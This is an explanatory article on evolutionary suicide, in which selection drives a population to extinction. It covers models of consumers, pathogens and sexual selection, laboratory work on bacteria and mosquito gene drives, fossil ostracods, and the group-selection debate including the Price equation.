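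At s = 0.15, the two populations settle at steady densities. Once s passes about 0.222, they cycle instead. The consumers multiply and deplete the resource, then starve while it recovers, which lets them multiply again. The swings widen as s rises, and at about 0.224 the resource drops so low that its Allee effect prevents it from recovering. Above that value, both populations die out, even if they start with plenty of resource and only a few consumers.

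In their other example, a version of a classic fishery model named after the biologist William Ricker, selection doesn't depend on how common the competing types are. Density changes from one generation to the next according to

next density = s × N² × exp(−N)

where s is the growth rate, which evolves. One factor of N represents the difficulty of finding a mate when the population is sparse, and the exponential represents crowding. A mutant with a growth rate 1 per cent higher than the residents' leaves 1 per cent more offspring than they do in every generation, at any density. The growth rate therefore always increases.

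A higher growth rate also makes the population overshoot and then crash. The formula produces its densest possible generation after one with a density of 2. When the growth rate s is 19.63, the densest generation has a density of 10.6 and the next has a density of 0.054, the level below which individuals find too few mates for the population to recover. At any higher growth rate, the worst crash falls below that level. The population is fluctuating chaotically by then, so it eventually comes close enough to the worst crash to die out.

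Both examples are consistent with the theorem about sudden boundaries, because viability ends suddenly in both. But they show that looking for a stable and an unstable steady state about to merge isn't enough. The danger to a fluctuating population depends on how close its lowest densities come to the threshold for recovery, which its average density could hide.

### Pathogens that never run short of contacts

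The theorem itself also has an exception. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found that pathogens can evolve to extinction while their host population declines gradually to zero. The pathogen's evolution drives the hosts extinct, which is called evolutionary murder, and the pathogen dies with them, which makes it evolutionary suicide as well.

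Their models assume that a host meets the same number of others however few hosts are left. This is a fair description of sexually transmitted infections, because animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce. It also suits herds, since a smaller herd occupies a smaller area and stays as tightly packed. For a new strain with virulence v′, meaning the extra death rate it causes in infected hosts, the invasion fitness is

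invasion fitness = T(v′)h − u − v′

where T is the transmission rate, h is the fraction of hosts that are still healthy and u is the hosts' ordinary death rate. (Boldin and Kisdi write α, β, x and μ for v, T, h and u.)

In the first numerical example, infected hosts have 70 per cent of the birth rate of healthy ones, and more virulent strains spread faster. As mild strains evolve greater virulence, a growing share of hosts becomes infected. The host population shrinks smoothly to zero at a virulence of 1.18, where selection still favours greater virulence.

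The theorem assumes that a mutant's invasion fitness has a definite value when the population is extinct, which isn't true here. The proof above relied on that assumption when it set N to zero to find how the mutant would grow in an empty habitat. In the pathogen model, the mutant's growth depends on the healthy fraction of hosts, which is zero divided by zero when there are no hosts.

In a small herd that is dying of a disease, many of the animals are already infected, whereas a pathogen that reaches an uninfected herd of the same size would have only healthy hosts to infect. Strains in the dying herd therefore compete for healthy hosts as strongly among the last few animals as they did among thousands.

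Extinction can also follow from evolution towards lower virulence. In another of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, strains that start with a virulence slightly above 6 evolve to be milder, because hosts with milder strains live longer and have more time to infect others. The disease becomes more common, more hosts suffer its effects, and the population dies out when virulence falls to 6. In the same model, strains that start out mild settle at a virulence of about 1, and the hosts survive. Boldin and Kisdi consider this route to extinction especially worrying when a pathogen jumps to a new host species, since the pathogen may be very harmful at first and then evolve to be milder.

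A change unrelated to the disease, such as a food shortage, can make a safe outcome fatal. In a version of the model where crowding lowers the birth rate, mild strains settle at a virulence of 0.84. If the hosts' death rate from other causes rises enough, the same strains evolve past a new extinction boundary at 0.845.

Boldin and Kisdi point out that this exception has a limit, because no animal can keep up its number of contacts when almost no others are left. If contacts eventually fall to zero with the number of hosts, and there is no Allee effect, the host population stays above zero and the theorem holds again. But contacts may not fall until so few hosts remain that they are likely to die out by chance anyway. In practice, this case differs from Matsuda and Abrams's deteriorating population because the danger arises at a definite, moderate value of the trait.

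### Warning signs

When extinction occurs because a stable and an unstable steady state merge, the population declines beforehand, but much of the decline may come late. In the body-size example above, density falls by about 18 per cent as size increases from 3 to 4. Between 4.9 and 5 it falls by 46 per cent, and then the population collapses. Someone who extended the early trend in a straight line would expect the population to last far longer than it does. An observer also can't tell from a decline whether the population is approaching suicide or undergoing deterioration, in which numbers may go on shrinking for a very long time.

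Where extinction comes through growing fluctuations, Parvinen and Dieckmann warn against relying on a gradual decline as a warning sign and suggest watching for changes in the size and timing of the swings. How early these changes appear depends on the model. In the Ricker example, the population starts to alternate between high and low generations at a growth rate of about 6.7, far below the 19.63 at which it goes extinct. In the consumer example, the equations give a harvesting intensity of 0.2222 for the start of sustained cycles and about 0.2238 for extinction, an increase of less than 1 per cent. When the cycles start, consumer density is only about 14 per cent below its peak.

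Sometimes neither sign is dependable. When Vitale and Kisdi add a second prey species to the model of timid prey, a steady population can reach the extinction boundary without cycling first. At first the populations return to their steady densities after any moderate disturbance. As the trait evolves, the largest disturbance they can recover from shrinks, until even a tiny one sets off swings that grow until the evolving prey dies out. Before that, the main sign would be that the populations take longer to settle after each disturbance, and an observer would have to follow them through several disturbances to notice it.

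They also find that a prey species can evolve into danger indirectly. Its evolution first allows another prey species to invade, one that lives in a different habitat or is active at different times. The newcomer supports the predators independently of the original prey, and only then can the original prey evolve to extinction. Data on the original prey and its predators from before the invasion would not reveal the extinction boundary, because the boundary did not exist yet.

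The fastest-declining species in a community of many may not be the one in most danger. Nguyen and Vural (2021), in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, simulated communities of 100 species whose effects on one another changed steadily as they evolved. Predictions based on each species' abundance and initial rate of decline correctly identified the first species to go extinct only 54 per cent of the time. In many of the other cases, a slowly declining species began to fall faster because of changes among the neighbours of its neighbours. Including these indirect effects raised the success rate to 93 per cent, but doing so requires knowing how strongly the species affect one another and how quickly those effects are changing.

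## Whether it happens in living populations

Researchers have watched selection drive populations to collapse in the laboratory, mostly in bacteria, where the process takes days. A case counts as shown if a trait spread because it benefited its carriers and the population then died out, while similar populations without the trait survived. A case is suggestive if researchers saw only part of this sequence or inferred it from a correlation. It is modelled if the extinction has happened only in equations, as with the greedy consumers and the timid prey.

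### Bacteria that share a digestive enzyme

In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, a protein that the cells must digest before they can absorb it. The cells release enzymes called proteases, which cut the gelatin into amino acids outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb them. The enzymes are a public good because even cells that don't make them benefit.

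Making proteases takes energy that a cell could have used to grow, and a normal cell makes them only when many other cells are nearby. Each cell releases a signalling molecule, and once enough of it has built up, a protein called LasR switches on the protease genes. A cell that has lost the *lasR* gene doesn't respond to the signal, so it makes no protease and saves the energy. Biologists call such cells cheaters.

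In ordinary flasks, non-producers hardly grew on gelatin by themselves. When Lynn and colleagues mixed them with producers, their share of the population rose from 1.0 to 4.3 per cent in 36 hours. The defect is therefore an advantage only to a cell with producers around it.

Extinction is hard to observe in a flask, where a culture grows until the food runs out, so Lynn and colleagues used a chemostat. A pump feeds fresh medium into this stirred vessel while an equal volume of culture flows out, taking cells with it. At the flow rate they chose, the population had to double every 5.8 hours to replace the cells it lost. They measured its density as optical density, which is based on how much light the culture blocks.

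Two cultures containing only producers settled at an optical density of about 0.30 and stayed there for the eight days of flow. Four other cultures, which started with 10 per cent non-producers, grew well for the first two days, while the pump was off, and declined once it was on. Their optical density fell below the detection limit in three cultures and to about 0.05 in the fourth. Both sets of cultures had the same medium and flow, so the environment alone can't have caused the collapse.

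Lynn and colleagues estimate that the vessel still holds about 100 million cells when the optical density is near the detection limit, so a culture may still contain cells when it can't be detected. But cells without protease can't grow on gelatin, and at this flow rate the pump would halve their number every 5.8 hours, removing all 100 million in a little over six days.

In the three cultures that collapsed completely, the share of non-producers rose to about 80 per cent and then levelled off. The mathematical model that Lynn and colleagues fitted to the experiment explains why. As non-producers take over, the producers become too sparse to trigger their own signal and stop making protease. Since the producers no longer use resources to make it, the non-producers lose their advantage. But by then neither type is making food, and the flow removes both. In the model of consumers and their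 resource, by contrast, greedier types kept their advantage to the end.

The signal also creates an Allee effect, since a population of producers that is too sparse makes no protease and can't feed itself. This is the kind of sudden boundary the theory requires. The fitted model also has a minimum level of investment. At high density its producers give up about 61 per cent of their possible growth to make the enzymes, and a population whose producers gave up less than about 25 per cent could not sustain itself. A cell that invested slightly less than its neighbours would grow faster, so selection should push investment down towards that minimum, although Lynn and colleagues tested only all-or-nothing investment.

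Their evidence has an important gap at the start of the process, because they added the non-producers by hand, at 10 per cent, partly so that the effect would appear within the time they had. In the two cultures that began with only producers, they found no non-producers when the flow started, but by the end of the experiment non-producers made up 3 per cent of one culture and 5 per cent of the other. The trait can therefore arise by mutation. Nobody saw such a culture collapse, but if non-producers spread as fast as they did in the flasks, their share would grow from 5 per cent to more than half in about three days. Lynn and colleagues also suggest that a starting share of 10 per cent may have been too high for safeguards that work against rare cheaters.

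In one of the collapsed cultures, a new kind of non-producer appeared and came to dominate the population as it collapsed, displacing the non-producers that Lynn and colleagues had added. The added non-producers were resistant to an antibiotic and the new ones were not, so the new ones were probably mutants descended from the producers. They probably didn't cause the collapse, since the model predicts that the original mixture would collapse without them.

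In the culture that survived at low density, the non-producers dwindled, probably because a faster-growing producer had evolved. But the density stayed below the level at which cells make protease, and the population did not recover during the experiment.

The experiment shows the second half of evolutionary suicide, from a sizeable minority of non-producers to collapse. Its evidence for the first half, from a single mutant to that minority, is only suggestive. The result also depends on the flow from the pump. In the model, a mixture of producers and non-producers collapses if and only if there is flow, and a fast enough flow removes even a population of pure producers. Steady losses are realistic, since most populations constantly lose members to death or emigration, but the rate of loss matters.

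### Bacteria that starve together

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that cooperates when food runs out. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a small minority turn into spores that can survive starvation. The other cells die or stay as they were. Some mutant strains make few or no spores when they starve alone, but form more than their share of the spores when they starve alongside normal cells.

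In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer took mixtures of normal and cheating strains through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some mixtures died out. In others, the cheaters persisted, either staying common and doing little damage or surviving a severe crash in numbers. In still others, the cheaters disappeared and the normal strain survived. Each round of starvation raises the cheaters' share of the spores, but it can also reduce the total number of spores, because there are fewer normal cells to build fruiting bodies. If the total falls low enough, the cheaters or the whole population can die out.

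Extinction is therefore one of several outcomes shown in this species too, but again the researchers made the mixtures themselves. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) explains that two of the cheating strains Velicer's group uses come from populations that had spent 1,000 generations in nutrient-rich liquid. Cells that never starve have no use for spores, so those strains could lose the ability to make them without exploiting other cells.

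The cheaters' advantage may also be smaller in soil than in the laboratory. When Schaal and colleagues grew cheaters and normal cells on plentiful food before mixing and starving them, the cheaters did better. This advantage was generally smaller or absent if one or both strains had grown on scarce food. Collapse may therefore be rare where food is usually short, even if it happens reliably among well-fed laboratory strains.

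Evolution can also save a population from extinction. In 2006 Velicer's group described a cheating strain that had evolved back into a cooperative one. According to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, most of the mixtures died out, but in one, a single mutation in the cheater's DNA produced a strain that made more surviving cells than either of the original two. The researchers called it Phoenix. It appeared only once, so it is evidence that rescue is possible, but not that it is likely.

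A mixture of strains can go extinct without evolutionary suicide. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), Fiegna and Velicer paired nine natural strains of *Myxococcus*, all of which made spores well alone. Most pairs made fewer spores together than apart, and one pair, mixed at low density, left no surviving spores. The strains in that pair harmed each other, and the population died out after a single round of starvation, before either strain had spread through it.

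Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into simpler sugars, which other cells can use too. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics*, followed hundreds of mixed populations of producers and non-producers for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough producers settled into a stable mixture of the two types. Small populations collapsed, but the share of producers rose during the collapse. Selection was working against the harmful trait, so these extinctions fail the test, although someone who knew only that a population containing non-producers had died out might have counted them.

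The non-producers hardly changed the density at which the large populations settled, but they still made those populations less able to recover from a shock. This isn't quite evolutionary deterioration, since the populations did not shrink, and population counts alone would not have revealed the damage.

### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Selection can also act on genes within an individual. A parent with one copy of a gene variant normally passes it to half of its offspring. Some variants get into more than half, and these can spread even if they harm the animals that carry them. Biologists call such variants selfish genetic elements. Engineers have built versions called gene drives to wipe out pests.

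*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a drive built for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that transmits malaria. The drive sits inside *doublesex*, a gene that directs sexual development, and encodes an enzyme that cuts the ordinary version of the gene in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Males that carry the drive develop normally, but females with two copies develop a mixture of male and female features, cannot bite and lay no eggs.

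Males with one copy of the drive passed it to 96 per cent of their offspring and females to 99 per cent, but those females produced only about half as many larvae as ordinary ones. In a male, the drive therefore leaves about 1.9 times as many copies as the ordinary version of the gene would. In a female, it leaves about as many copies as the ordinary version would, because its near-certain inheritance offsets the loss of larvae. Averaged over the two sexes, the drive increases by about 45 per cent per generation relative to the ordinary version while it is rare, even though males that carry it have no more offspring and females have far fewer.

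Kyrou and colleagues started two cages with 600 mosquitoes each, a quarter of which were males with one copy of the drive. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by the seventh generation, and the eighth produced no eggs. In the other, the same happened in generations 11 and 12.

These were small cages in which each generation replaced the last all at once. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in indoor cages of 4.7 cubic metres, where old and young mosquitoes lived together and could swarm, rest and search for food. All four populations that received the drive died out within 245 to 311 days, while two populations without it kept laying thousands of eggs. Egg numbers fell clearly only after the drive had replaced more than 90 per cent of the ordinary copies of the gene, so egg counts alone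 would have given little warning.

Earlier drives failed because of resistance. One that Kyrou and colleagues describe disabled a different fertility gene, but by the second generation some mosquitoes had working versions of that gene that the enzyme could no longer cut. Selection favoured these versions, and the drive stopped spreading. The stretch of *doublesex* that the later drive targets hardly varies among wild mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it make females sterile. No working resistant version appeared in either set of cage experiments, but Kyrou and colleagues warn that one could appear in larger populations or over a longer time.

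This shows that a genetic element can spread by its own advantage until the population is gone. The drive's spread counts as evolutionary suicide if the competitors are versions of a gene, but not if they are individual mosquitoes, because carriers do not leave more offspring than non-carriers. Engineers also designed the drive, and they chose a target where resistance was unlikely. A harmful element that arises by mutation has no such help, and the failure of the earlier drives suggests that resistance could often stop it.

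All of these eliminations took place in cages. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer drive that sterilizes females carrying even one copy. It eliminated caged populations only with repeated releases, so it depends on people to keep adding it. In November 2026, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* described gene-drive research as nearing Africa.

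### Competition for mates

The Irish elk, an extinct deer whose males grew antlers weighing up to 40 kilograms, is a popular example of a species that supposedly evolved itself to death. Haldane made a similar suggestion about animals with enormous horns. Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, argue that a species is very unlikely to drive itself extinct in this way while its environment stays the same.

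Suppose males with large antlers live half as long as other males. Selection then favours large antlers only if they bring more than twice as many matings a year. As survival gets worse, the required advantage grows without limit. The antlers don't shorten females' lives, so females come to outnumber males, and even a male with small antlers has little trouble finding a mate. Selection should start to favour smaller antlers long before there are too few males to mate with all the females.

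Changes in the environment could make large antlers fatal. Kokko and Brooks imagine a species in which males with large antlers replace the others over 500 ordinary years, but die in an occasional catastrophic year. If a catastrophe comes every 20 years on average, the chance of 500 years without one is about 1 in 70 billion, so some small-antlered males will almost certainly remain to survive it. If catastrophes come every 5,000 years on average, that chance is about 90 per cent, and the first catastrophe will probably kill every male. The Irish elk may be an example, since several researchers think its antlers became too great a burden when the climate changed. Selection would then have contributed to the extinction, but an outside event would still have been necessary.

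The argument also changes if the harm falls on females. Kokko and Brooks calculate the effect of a gene variant that gives males five times the mating success but cuts a female's number of offspring by 70 per cent. It spreads until 59 per cent of individuals carry it. The population can still grow by 2.7 per cent a generation if females without the variant have 1.75 daughters each, but if they have 1.65, it shrinks by about 3 per cent a generation until it is extinct.

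Selection doesn't reverse here, because males compete for a share of the available females just as strongly in a small population as in a large one. For a similar reason, the theorem about sudden boundaries doesn't apply to the pathogens that never run short of contacts. Kokko and Brooks don't know why this kind of conflict doesn't destroy more species. One possibility they mention is that females quickly evolve defences.

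Their numbers are invented, but they cite an experiment that supports the claim that competition harms the population. Holland and Rice (1999) forced fruit flies to be monogamous for 47 generations, so that males no longer had to compete for mates. These flies became more productive than flies whose males did compete. Competition among males had therefore been holding down reproduction, though not by enough to endanger the population, and extinction is only modelled.

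William Muir and Richard Howard (1999) similarly combined measurements with a model in *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success* to study what would happen if fish with an added growth gene escaped into the wild. They took two effects from work on medaka, a small Japanese fish: large males win more matings, and young that carry the gene survive less well. Their model predicted that a few escaped fish could spread the gene through a wild population and drive that population extinct. They called this the Trojan gene hypothesis.

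As a simplified example, suppose each fish has only one copy of every gene, males with the growth gene get four times as many matings as other males, and the gene kills 30 per cent of the young that carry it and would otherwise survive. While the gene is rare, it multiplies 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary version through males and 0.7 times as fast through females, or 1.75 times on average. Once every fish has it, no male has a mating advantage, but the gene still kills the same share of the young. The ordinary version can't return, because the few males with it would get too few matings.

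Whether the population then dies out depends on how fast it could grow without the gene. If it could grow by a factor of more than about 1.43 per generation when uncrowded, it would survive the loss at a lower density. Many fish lay far more eggs than can survive to adulthood, so the deaths of some young may leave more food for the others.

The two effects have been seen in experiments, but the extinction has only been modelled, and the mating advantage doesn't hold for every fish species. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* (2013) describes a paternity test of 1,138 young from a mixed group of carp with and without an added growth hormone gene. Males of both kinds and of all sizes had fathered offspring. Carp spawn in groups, where a large male can't easily keep the others away. The Trojan gene hypothesis applies only to species in which larger fish mate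 more, and this has to be checked for each one.

### Fossils and living species

The strongest evidence from nature comes from ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells that fossilise well. In cytheroid ostracods, males have longer shells relative to their height than females do. Biologists think the extra length makes room for the male sexual organs, which can take up a third of the body. In *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism*, Fernandes Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017) tested this idea by comparing the organs with the shells in living ostracods, and found that the two are related. The difference between male and female shells can therefore be used as a rough measure of how much the males of an extinct species invested in competition for mates.

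The same team used this measure in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (2018), a study of 93 species that lived in what is now the southern United States in the 18 million years before the dinosaurs died out. They estimated that the species with the highest male investment went extinct at about ten times the rate of those with the lowest.

This is a large difference, and the study measured actual extinctions, whereas studies of living species have to use substitutes such as declining numbers. But it compares species with one another, so it doesn't show that male investment was rising within a species before it disappeared, or that males who invested more were still leaving more offspring at the end. High investment might only have made a species less able to cope with changes in its environment, as in Kokko and Brooks's model of catastrophes. The ostracods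 are suggestive evidence that competition for mates raises the risk of extinction, and weaker evidence that it causes extinction on its own.

Results from living animals are mixed. Kokko and Brooks cite a study of birds introduced to Oahu and Tahiti, in which species whose sexes differed markedly in colour were more likely to die out. They also cite a study of Central European birds that found no link between such differences and recent population changes.

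Other candidates are traits that selection favours within a species but that seem to make the whole species more vulnerable. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A self-fertilising plant is both mother and father to its seeds, so it passes on more copies of its genes than a plant that is only their mother. Its descendants may do well for a very long time, but they mix their genes less and may adapt more slowly when conditions change. These cases are suggestive at best, because a species that dies out when it can't keep up with changing conditions has failed to adapt, even if selection made it inflexible.

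To prove that a wild population had destroyed itself, a researcher would need to know that carriers of the trait were leaving more offspring than their neighbours right up to the collapse. Fossils preserve shapes and approximate dates but not numbers of offspring. In the models, the final decline can also be very fast. If the same happens in nature, the generations that matter most would leave few or no remains. Changes in climate, competitors, predators or diseases over the same period could have caused the extinction instead.

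Comparing many species helps, because an outside cause is unlikely to affect only those with a particular trait. But related species share many traits, so the one a researcher measures may not be the one that matters. Jablonski also points out that most groups of related species are small at any one time, so chance can easily remove the few that have a given trait. He recommends statistical methods that estimate the effects of individual organisms' traits, such as body size, alongside the effects of traits of the species as a whole, such as the size of its range.

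Populations that destroy themselves quickly would also be missing from any survey of living ones. Kokko and Brooks give an example from plants with separate male and female individuals. When insects are plentiful, selection can make male flowers showier than female ones. If insects then become scarce, the few that remain visit mostly the males, and the females produce few seeds. Wind pollination is more common among plants with separate sexes than among flowering plants in general. Vamosi and Otto, who modeled this process in 2002, speculate that this is because many insect-pollinated species with separate sexes have already died out. The pattern fits their idea, but it would also appear if separate sexes evolve more often in plants that already rely on the wind.

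## Whether selection among groups can prevent ruin

In the models, selection for ordinary traits such as heavier harvesting or faster growth can destroy a population. Parvinen and Dieckmann therefore ask why life generally persists. Evolutionary suicide may be fairly common. An enormous number of species have died out, and fossils seldom show whether a species ruined itself. Alternatively, something may usually stop a ruinous trait before it reaches the extinction boundary.

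Of the brakes on evolutionary suicide, biologists have argued most about group-level selection, the change that occurs when some groups outlast or outgrow others. Suppose consumers live in many separate patches. In one patch, selection raises harvesting until the consumers destroy their food and die out. Once the food has grown back, more restrained consumers move in from another patch. If this happens often enough, restraint could persist in the species even though it becomes less common within every patch.

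### The dispute over the good of the group

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards built a general theory on this idea in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals keep their numbers below the level that would exhaust their food. For instance, they compete for territories, and the losers do not breed that year. An animal that holds back has fewer young than it could, so selection within its group should remove the habit. Wynne-Edwards answered that groups without the habit exhausted their food and died out.

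Other biologists were unconvinced. In an interview for Web of Stories, John Maynard Smith recalled a conversation in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, in which all four agreed that the theory was interesting but false. They thought William Hamilton's work on help between relatives was right, so they invented the term "kin selection" to distinguish it from the theory they rejected.

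Maynard Smith made his objection in 1964 with an imaginary species of mouse that lives in haystacks. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and start again. Docile mice stop breeding when the haystack is crowded, and aggressive ones don't. Maynard Smith assumed that if the founders carry even one aggressive gene, aggression takes over the haystack completely before the mice leave. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 9*, part of a series that defends group selection, objects that this assumption puts docile mice at the greatest possible disadvantage.

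The assumption makes group-level selection very weak. A female and her mate carry four copies of the gene between them, so if half of all copies in the population are docile, only one haystack in 16 starts without an aggressive copy. Each of these haystacks would have to send out 15 times as many mice as each of the others just to keep the docile gene's share at half. Even if nearly every copy were docile, a haystack without an aggressive copy would have to send out more than four times as many.

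George Williams argued more broadly in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that a benefit to a group is usually a by-product of what individuals do for themselves, and that harm to a group can build up in the same way. In the chapter "The Scientific Study of Adaptation", he complained that biologists tend to think of a population as something adapted, when it is part of the environment to which each individual must adapt. Evolutionary suicide is an extreme case of the harm he described.

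These arguments persuaded most evolutionary biologists that group-level selection is a weak force. The main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, was a problem that Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within". Altruists may help their group, but its selfish members benefit without helping, so they become more common.

Later theorists of multilevel selection, who study selection within and among groups together, accept that subversion happens and ask how strong it is. According to ProSocial World's *Williams' rule and its relevance for positive change efforts*, the part of Williams's argument that survived is that a group can evolve into a well-adapted unit only if selection among groups is strong enough to overcome selection within them. Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, disagree with Williams about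 group selection but say that nobody can ignore his book.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up genetics in London, published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two kinds of selection. Steven Frank gives a simple version in *The Price Equation Program*:

change in the average of p = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Here p is the share of a group's members that carry a trait, Δp is the change in that share within the group over one generation, and w is the group's growth divided by the average growth of all groups. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with a larger share of carriers tend to grow faster, and E is the average over the groups. The first term measures selection among groups. The second measures selection within them and gives more weight to fast-growing groups because they contribute more of the next generation.

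As an invented example, take two groups of 100 consumers each. Some consumers are restrained and the rest are greedy.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring of restrained consumers | 228 | 16 | 244 |
| Offspring of greedy consumers | 72 | 84 | 156 |
| Restrained share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Restrained share of the offspring | 76% | 16% | 61% |

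Restrained consumers leave fewer offspring than greedy ones in both groups, 2.85 each against 3.6 in group A and 0.8 against 1.05 in group B. Their share falls by 4 percentage points within each group. But it rises by 11 points in the two groups combined, because group A triples in size while group B doesn't grow.

The groups double on average, so w is 1.5 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The covariance is the average of (w − 1) × (p − 0.5). That product is 0.5 × 0.3 for group A and −0.5 × −0.3 for group B, so the covariance is 0.15. The second term is the average of 1.5 × −0.04 and 0.5 × −0.04, which is −0.04. The two terms add up to 0.11, which is the 11-point rise.

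This gain lasts only if something keeps re-creating differences between the groups. If the two groups stayed separate for ever, greedy consumers would go on gaining in each until no restrained ones were left. If all the offspring mixed and then split into two groups that were both 61 per cent restrained, the groups would grow equally fast, so the covariance would be zero and the restrained share would fall.

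*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) shows how large the differences must be. Let r be the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. Selection among groups has weight r, and selection within groups has weight 1 − r. In the example, r is 0.36. If founders join groups at random, r starts at about one divided by the number of founders in each group. With ten founders per group, selection among groups must be more than nine times as strong as selection within them for restraint to spread, and with a hundred, more than 99 times as strong.

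Group-level selection can therefore spread restraint even in groups with a lot of internal conflict. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) distinguishes this from the stronger claim that groups are themselves adapted. He shows that groups will look as if designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, as when all their members are clones. He writes that confusing the two claims contributed to the earlier controversy.

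### When there is only one group

With a single group, the group's p is the average p, so the covariance between p and group growth is zero, and all the change comes from selection within the group. If the 200 consumers in the example lived as one group and the greedy ones left more offspring than the restrained ones, greed would spread no matter how close the group was to the extinction boundary.

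When there is only one group, even its death does not select against greed. If one group among many dies, its w is zero, and the surviving, more restrained groups produce the next generation. But if the only group dies, the average growth is also zero, so w becomes zero divided by zero, and there is no next generation in which restraint could be more common.

Dividing the population into groups doesn't help if all the groups depend on the same food, because restrained groups go hungry too when greedy groups deplete it. The covariance is then zero at best, and it is negative if greedy groups also get more of what remains. In 1964, Maynard Smith made the related point that restrained groups lose their advantage if a neighbouring group that outstrips its own food supply can move straight onto theirs.

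The Price equation is true of any population because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't predict what will happen. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a definition of selection is useful even though it predicts nothing. When there is only one group, the definition alone makes the first term zero, whatever else is true of the group.

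### What group-level selection needs

Selection among groups can limit the spread of a ruinous trait if there are many groups, they differ in the trait, few individuals move between them, and surviving groups replace those that die out.

A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose every group is either restrained or greedy. In each generation, mutation turns a fraction u of the restrained groups greedy, and a fraction e of the greedy groups die out. Each greedy group also sends out migrants, which would convert other groups at a rate m if all the others were restrained. Copies of surviving groups, chosen at random, fill the empty places. If G is the fraction of groups that are greedy, it changes in each generation by about

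(1 − G) × (u + mG − eG)

If e is greater than u + m, the greedy fraction settles at u/(e − m). Otherwise greed takes over every group.

Suppose greedy groups last 50 generations on average, mutation makes one in 1,000 restrained groups greedy each generation, and a greedy group's migrants convert another group once in 100 generations. A tenth of the groups are then greedy at any time. If the migrants convert another group once in 50 generations instead, restraint disappears. Restraint also disappears at the original rate of migration if greed takes 1,000 generations to destroy a group. Selection among groups is therefore better at preventing quick ruin than slow ruin.

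The more groups there are, the less likely they are all to be greedy at once by chance. If each group is greedy a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, two groups will both be greedy one time in 100, and ten groups will all be greedy one time in 10 billion. Real groups are not independent, since migrants carry greed from one to another, so they will all be greedy at once more often than this.

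*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) analyses a more realistic model, in which a group can contain any mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators. Groups copy themselves at rates that depend on how many cooperators they contain, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen group. One parameter measures the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

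A breeder can supply all four conditions. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* uses animal husbandry to illustrate how selecting whole groups ties each animal's success to that of its group. William Muir, one of the two biologists behind the Trojan gene hypothesis, did this with laying hens kept several to a cage. Breeding from the best individual layers can backfire in such cages, because a hen may lay well by bullying her cage mates. Muir housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. In results he published in 1996, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 to about 9 per cent in a few generations, and yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed.

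Muir's unselected comparison hens lived one to a cage, so other changes from year to year may account for some of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that group-level selection can work quickly, but weaker evidence that it does so in nature, where no breeder keeps families apart, removes the worst groups and replaces them with the offspring of the best.

### Other brakes

Muir's cages held sisters and half-sisters, which made the cages differ from one another. Biologists can also describe the effect of relatedness directly with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping if r × b is greater than c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Gardner explains that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same total effect of selection, so the decades-long debate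 over which was more important had little substance.

Reece, Pollitt and colleagues (2011), in *The Meaning of Death*, apply Hamilton's rule to malaria parasites. Too many parasites may kill the host or the mosquito before the parasites can move on, so the survivors could benefit if some destroyed themselves. When one clone makes up the whole infection, relatedness (r) is 1, and selection favours self-destruction whenever the others gain more than the dying parasite loses. If the gain is twice the loss, r must be above a half. In a mixed infection, much of the benefit goes to rival clones, and the parasites face a tragedy of the commons. Researchers have seen signs of programmed cell death in these parasites, but Reece and colleagues say no one has tested the idea that it serves to limit the infection.

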